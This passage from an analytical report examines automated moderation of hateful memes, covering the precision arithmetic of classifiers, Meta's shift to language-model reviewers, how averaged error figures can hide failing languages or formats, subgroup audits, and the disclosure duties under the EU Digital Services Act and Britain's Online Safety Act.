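That advantage may be overstated. The simulation uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure the benefit, but a platform can't prevent engagement that has already happened. The result holds only if early engagement predicts later engagement well. The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see, which is optimistic given how often the trained annotators disagreed.

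Tonneau and colleagues call large reductions financially feasible because they would cost less than the maximum fines for failing to moderate. For English, preventing 80 percent of engagement would cost 1.3 percent of revenue, while the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10 percent of turnover. A large platform could therefore afford the reviewers, but hiring them might not save money, since regulators may impose much smaller fines or none.

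They also conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their resources, not because of technical limits. The evidence supports the claim about resources better than the claim about technical limits. Five months after posting, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online, and more reviewers would have helped. But Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, partly because the detector ranked Arabic tweets less well, so a better detector would reduce the number of people needed.

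Memes would probably cost more per item to review. Tonneau and colleagues chose a rate of 100 tweets an hour, the top of the range reported for moderators, because tweets are short and contain no images.

### When the queue is already filtered

Platforms can improve precision by running a classifier only on posts that users have reported or that filters needing less computing power have marked as suspicious. These posts include a much higher share of harmful memes than a random feed. If 20 percent of the memes in this queue are harmful, the classifier with 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a precision of 80 percent.

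This is right for a classifier that judges only reported posts, if its false-alarm rate on them stays low. That is doubtful, because people report harmless memes that resemble harmful ones or annoy them, and classifiers tend to get these memes wrong. If the false-alarm rate on reported posts is 20 percent instead of 5, precision falls to 50 percent.

The same problem arises when a second classifier checks the memes that the first one flags. If the second had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would flag 64 harmful and 25 harmless memes out of the 575 flagged in the feed with 1 percent harmful memes. This would raise precision from 14 to 72 percent. But if both classifiers treat the name of a religious group as a sign of hate, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

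Filtering also lowers recall across the platform. If users report 30 percent of harmful memes and the classifier catches 80 percent of those, the system catches 24 percent of all harmful memes. Users are especially unlikely to report memes in communities whose members approve of them.

The reply does not apply when a platform scans every upload, because harmful content is then as rare in the classifier's input as in the whole feed. In January 2025, Meta moved from looking for hateful content itself towards relying on user reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. A classifier that handles those reports should have better precision than one that scans everything, but it cannot catch a hateful meme that nobody reports.

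## Meta's move to AI moderation and what the law makes it disclose

When Meta began relying more on user reports in January 2025, people still reviewed many of the posts that its systems and users flagged. Large language models have since taken over much of that work. Meta says the models make fewer mistakes than people, but its figures are averages over many languages and kinds of post.

### From fewer removals to AI reviewers

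Meta removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). From January it limited its own searches mainly to illegal content and severe violations. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal.

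Meta reported that by the end of March 2025 it had halved the number of moderation mistakes it made in the United States. It was also removing much less content. Facebook took action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content that quarter, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations, which is plausible because Meta had raised its thresholds. Meta replies that the prevalence of most kinds of banned content hardly changed. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, and that of graphic violence rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent.

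Meta was already testing language models at that time. It used them to take posts out of reviewers' queues when the models classified the posts as harmless with high confidence, and said the models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take on much more of this work "over the next few years". Meta would rely less on outside contractors, but people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The other published results covered impersonation, stolen accounts, and fraudulent websites and ads, but not hate speech or memes, where the right decision depends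 more on tone and cultural references.

By June, language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise this to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents the planned figure in its headline as a share of staff. The two shares could be quite different, since the requests left for people may be the hardest and take the longest.

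Employees told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance, which Meta denied. Meta had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own new model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a similar account that Meta employees gave the Guardian in November. The employees said the AI systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rule. Some teams had shrunk by a third or a half, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

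These accounts can't establish whether mistakes have become more common. The employees are anonymous, may fear for their jobs, and are more likely to hear about a wrongful removal than a correct one. But they describe problems in areas where researchers have found meme classifiers to be weak.

Meta replied that its newer systems make on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules, and find 10 percent more violations. It added that users can appeal.

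### The case for automation

Facebook and Instagram users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which is more than people could ever check. If one person can review 800 items a day, checking 200 billion in a quarter would take about 4 million reviewers. Software therefore has to choose which posts get any attention. The dispute is about who should make the decision once a post has been flagged.

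Language models have advantages in language coverage and speed. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. For a language with no reviewers, even a mediocre model may be an improvement. Meta also says it can add capacity in any language when needed. Recruiting and training reviewers takes longer, which matters when a hateful meme spreads after an attack.

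Automation can also spare people from looking at disturbing images all day, which the Oversight Board's co-chairs list among its potential benefits (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also hope for fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users.

Human review is not a very high standard for AI moderation to beat, either. Two human reviewers let the Holocaust-denying Squidward meme stay on Instagram, and people added the harmless Colombian cartoon to Meta's matching bank.

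The best published evidence that the models work on a live platform is about nudity. Meta reports that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. It credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement.

Meta said in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence too, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the model that measures prevalence misses the same posts as the model that enforces the rules, those posts stay on the platform but aren't counted. Missing 30 of every 100 violations would lower measured prevalence from 0.10 to 0.07 percent without any change in what users see. There is no evidence that this happened with nudity, but changes in measurement can have effects of this size. Meta attributed an apparent rise in the prevalence of nudity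 on Instagram in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 percent, to changes in how its reviewers were trained and how they labelled samples.

A model's mistakes are also less varied than those of thousands of reviewers. If it misreads a symbol, it will probably do so in every post, much as a matching bank repeats one wrong decision. Different platforms may make the same mistakes, because most build on a few existing models. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers* makes this point and warns that the data used to build these models often contain too little speech by protesters and dissidents.

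### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" means

The 13 and 10 percent are relative changes, given without the underlying error rates. Suppose human moderators remove 1,000 posts, of which 910 break the rules and 90 do not. With 13 percent fewer mistakes and 10 percent more violations found, the models would wrongly remove 78 posts and correctly remove 1,001. Precision would rise from 91 to about 93 percent, which is a useful gain, but about 7 percent of removals would still be wrong.

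The models may also miss many violations. If people find 500 of every 1,000, models that find 10 percent more would find 550 and leave 450 on the platform.

It is unclear which people Meta compared the models with. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only once it consistently does better than current methods. Those experts' decisions may therefore be the ones counted as correct, and the models may be compared with ordinary reviewers. A "mistake" would then be a disagreement with Meta's experts. If the experts don't know that a picture has become a hateful code in some community, a model that also misses it would be marked correct.

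Training could make this worse. According to heise, the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on users' appeals. They may have picked up the reviewers' habits, including any tendency to treat swearing or the name of a religious group as a sign of hate.

In November Meta attributed these two figures to its "latest tests", but The Decoder had already reported them in June, from tests since March, when Meta was only beginning to switch to Muse Spark. The figures may therefore describe the older system, although two different models could happen to get the same results. Meta could settle this by publishing the model version and test date.

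Meta also publishes the overall precision of its enforcement, by people and machines together. It reports that precision averaged about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label a sample of the posts that Meta acted on, in several languages, and Meta turns the results into one global estimate. The estimate covers most enforcement actions but does not account for harmful posts that Meta left up.

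Meta has also said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1 percent of all content. This percentage is low mainly because nearly all content is harmless and stays up, so it isn't comparable to a precision of 91 percent. For 200 billion posts, 0.1 percent would be 200 million wrongful removals.

### How an average can hide a failing group

The invented results below match both of Meta's percentages exactly. People and models judge the same posts in three languages.

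| Language | Wrongful removals, people | Wrongful removals, models | Violations found, people | Violations found, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 620 | 4,000 | 4,480 |
| Spanish | 150 | 150 | 750 | 820 |
| Arabic | 50 | 100 | 250 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 5,000 | 5,500 |

Overall, the models make 13 percent fewer wrongful removals than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. In Arabic, they make twice as many wrongful removals and find 20 percent fewer violations. One in three of their Arabic removals is wrong, compared with one in six for human reviewers. The overall figures don't reflect this because English posts far outnumber Arabic ones.

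Smaller groups can do even worse without affecting the average much. Let w be a group's share of the mistakes that people make, k the factor by which the group's mistakes change when models take over, and m the same factor for all other posts. Then

overall change = w × k + (1 − w) × m

Suppose a new meme format accounts for 1 percent of the mistakes people make, and the models make 17 percent fewer mistakes than people on everything else (m = 0.83). If the models make 4.8 times as many mistakes as people on the new format, they still make 13 percent fewer overall. A community that mostly posts in that format would see much worse moderation while Meta's average improved.

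A figure that covers a long period can also hide a short rise in errors. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's number of false positives for what Meta calls "a very brief period". If that period was three days, the bug would have raised the quarter's total by only about 3 percent. If the models misread a new symbol for a few weeks, the errors would be just as hard to see in a half-yearly figure.

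None of this shows that Meta's models are worse in Arabic or on new memes. The published averages could be the same whether the models had improved in every group or were failing seriously in several.

### Auditing by subgroup

Finding out would require separate error rates for the groups where models are most likely to fail. The most useful breakdowns for memes are:

- language and country, with dialects separated where they differ a lot;
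- format, such as captioned pictures, screenshots, drawings, videos and images in comments;
- policy area, so that good results on scams cannot offset poor ones on hate speech;
- age, with memes that first appeared after the model's training data ended kept apart from older ones;
- purpose, so that posts condemning or reporting hate have their own false-alarm rate.

Each result should include both wrongful removals and missed violations, along with the human error rate on the same posts. It should also include whether the people and the model saw the surrounding caption and comments.

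Measuring wrongful removals this way is affordable for a large company. If about 9 percent of removals are wrong, the number of removals that reviewers need to label to estimate this within 2 percentage points is

n = 1.96² × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.02² = 787

Twenty-four languages and five formats make 120 groups, which would need about 94,000 labels in total. HateDay, an academic dataset, contains more labelled tweets than that. A random global sample would be much less useful, because a group that makes up 1 percent of a sample of 10,000 would have only 100 labels, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Auditors would instead need to sample extra posts from small groups, then give those posts less weight when calculating the global average.

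Missed violations take more work to measure, because auditors have to find rare harmful posts among those left up. If 0.29 percent of posts are hateful, as in the HateDay samples, auditors would have to review about 34,500 random posts to find 100 hateful ones. They would have to repeat this for each language, and many more times if they also wanted results by format.

Even if the model were equally accurate in all 120 groups, about six would fall outside their 95 percent margins by chance. Auditors should therefore test the worst groups again on new posts before drawing conclusions.

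### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board may already have some of this information. In March 2026, Aswad and colleagues urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes an inquiry into language models in moderation that it opened on October 1. The inquiry will produce guidance for the whole industry.

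The Board asked for evidence on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders can test and audit the systems. It also asked about images, video and languages with little training data. Its analysis will draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system. The Board could therefore learn how accuracy differs between groups but be unable to publish it, as with the number of removals in the Colombian cartoon case.

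One response came from CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism in English and Arabic and works with Meta as a trusted partner. Its submission gives examples of several kinds of shift. In an AI-generated video, Hitler dances in front of Auschwitz next to a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. This is a concept shift, because an ordinary picture has taken on a new meaning. An Arabic post praising an attacker has dots between its letters to evade automated detection, which is closer to a covariate shift because the message stays the same.

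The meaning of other examples depends on the surrounding post. Commenters on a news report about the murder of Israeli embassy workers praised Hitler as "the half moustache guy", according to The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate*. A system that checks each comment separately could easily miss this.

CyberWell recommends testing models on dialects, slang, irony and coded language, and sending complex cases to people, especially after violent incidents. It also wants platforms to report error rates and appeals regularly. These requests are sensible. CyberWell also recommends that platforms work with outside experts, but it has an interest in this because it develops datasets and evaluation tools itself. It chose its examples to illustrate difficult content, so they don't show how often language models fail.

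### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires platforms to publish some of the missing figures. Its strictest rules apply to very large platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Five of its provisions are the most relevant.

| Article | What the platform must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Describe its automated moderation tools, their purposes and safeguards, and give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error | Error rates by format |
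| 17 | Give affected users reasons for a restriction, including whether automated tools found the post or made the decision | How often such decisions are wrong |
| 20 | Let users complain free of charge, and not decide complaints solely by automated means | How closely a person must look at each complaint |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | Which groups of posts the auditors test |
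| 42 | Break the accuracy indicators down by official language of the member states | Languages such as Arabic and Hindi |

The language breakdown in Article 42 is the most useful of these for checking Meta's claim, because it should show a gap if a model did well in English and badly in Hungarian. But the staff complaints concern languages other than English in general, and the breakdown only has to cover official languages of EU countries, which leaves out many of the languages used on Meta's platforms. The Act doesn't require a separate figure for Arabic, for example, though millions of people in Europe read and write it.

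*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now sets a common template for these reports. Very large platforms report on January to June and July to December, and must publish within two months of the end of each period. Accuracy figures for the first half of 2026, when Meta was handing over much of its review work to AI, were due by the end of August. The 91 and 92 percent figures in Meta's separate global report cannot replace them, because they combine all languages and mix automated decisions with human ones.

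Even an error rate by language can mislead if the platform counts only the removals it overturns on appeal. Suppose automated tools remove 10,000 posts in one language and 900 of the removals are wrong. If a fifth of the wrongly removed posts are appealed and every appeal succeeds, the platform overturns 180 removals and calculates an error rate of 1.8 percent, when the true rate is 9 percent. Having independent reviewers label a sample of removals would avoid this problem, but neither method counts the harmful memes that the tools missed.

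Article 17 covers posts that a platform hides or ranks lower as well as those it removes, so it applies to the hidden posts that Meta's employees described. Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public EU database, which records the type of content and whether the decision was automated. Researchers can use it to count automated removals of images from month to month, but they can't calculate an error rate because the records don't show whether each removal was right. The "image" category also doesn't separate memes from other pictures.

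The Act requires more human involvement in appeals than Meta has promised. Meta says people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it hasn't promised this for appeals about single posts. In the EU, qualified staff must supervise those decisions too. "Supervise" could mean that a person reads every complaint about a meme, or that one person oversees a system that handles thousands. The second reading would do little for a user whose joke the model misclassified both in the original decision and on appeal.

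The audits could fill some of these gaps. According to its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports*, Meta publishes the auditors' reports and its own assessments of risks to society. Auditors could ask for error rates on screenshots, or on memes less than three months old, but the Act doesn't require them to. Article 40 also lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks to society, and that data could support an independent test.

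### What Britain asks of automated detection

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 focuses more on whether platforms have suitable systems than on whether they publish those systems' error rates. Platforms must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. If they use automated detection for this purpose, their terms of service must explain what kind of technology it is, when they use it and how it works. Users can complain if they think content was removed because the platform used the technology in a way its terms did not describe.

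Ofcom, the regulator, recommends measures in codes of practice. In its first codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, it asks large services to set targets for the speed and accuracy of their moderation. It recommends automated matching mainly for known images of child sexual abuse, and asks services doing this matching to balance precision and recall and have people check a share of the matches. Before recommending automated detection, Ofcom must consider the technology's accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias.

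Hateful memes get less attention under these rules. The duties on illegal content cover a meme that unlawfully stirs up racial hatred, but many memes that break Meta's rules are legal in Britain. An accuracy target can also be an average over all content, and the codes don't require a platform to publish its results.

Ofcom can demand more from the largest registered services, because it chooses what their yearly transparency reports must contain. It could probably ask for error rates by language, format or age of content.

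Neither the DSA nor the Online Safety Act appears to require platforms to report error rates by format. The DSA's half-yearly reports allow comparison between periods, but platforms do not have to separate new memes from old ones within a period. A model could therefore get steadily worse at recognising new hate symbols while its reported accuracy hardly changed, as long as most of the posts it judged were of familiar kinds.
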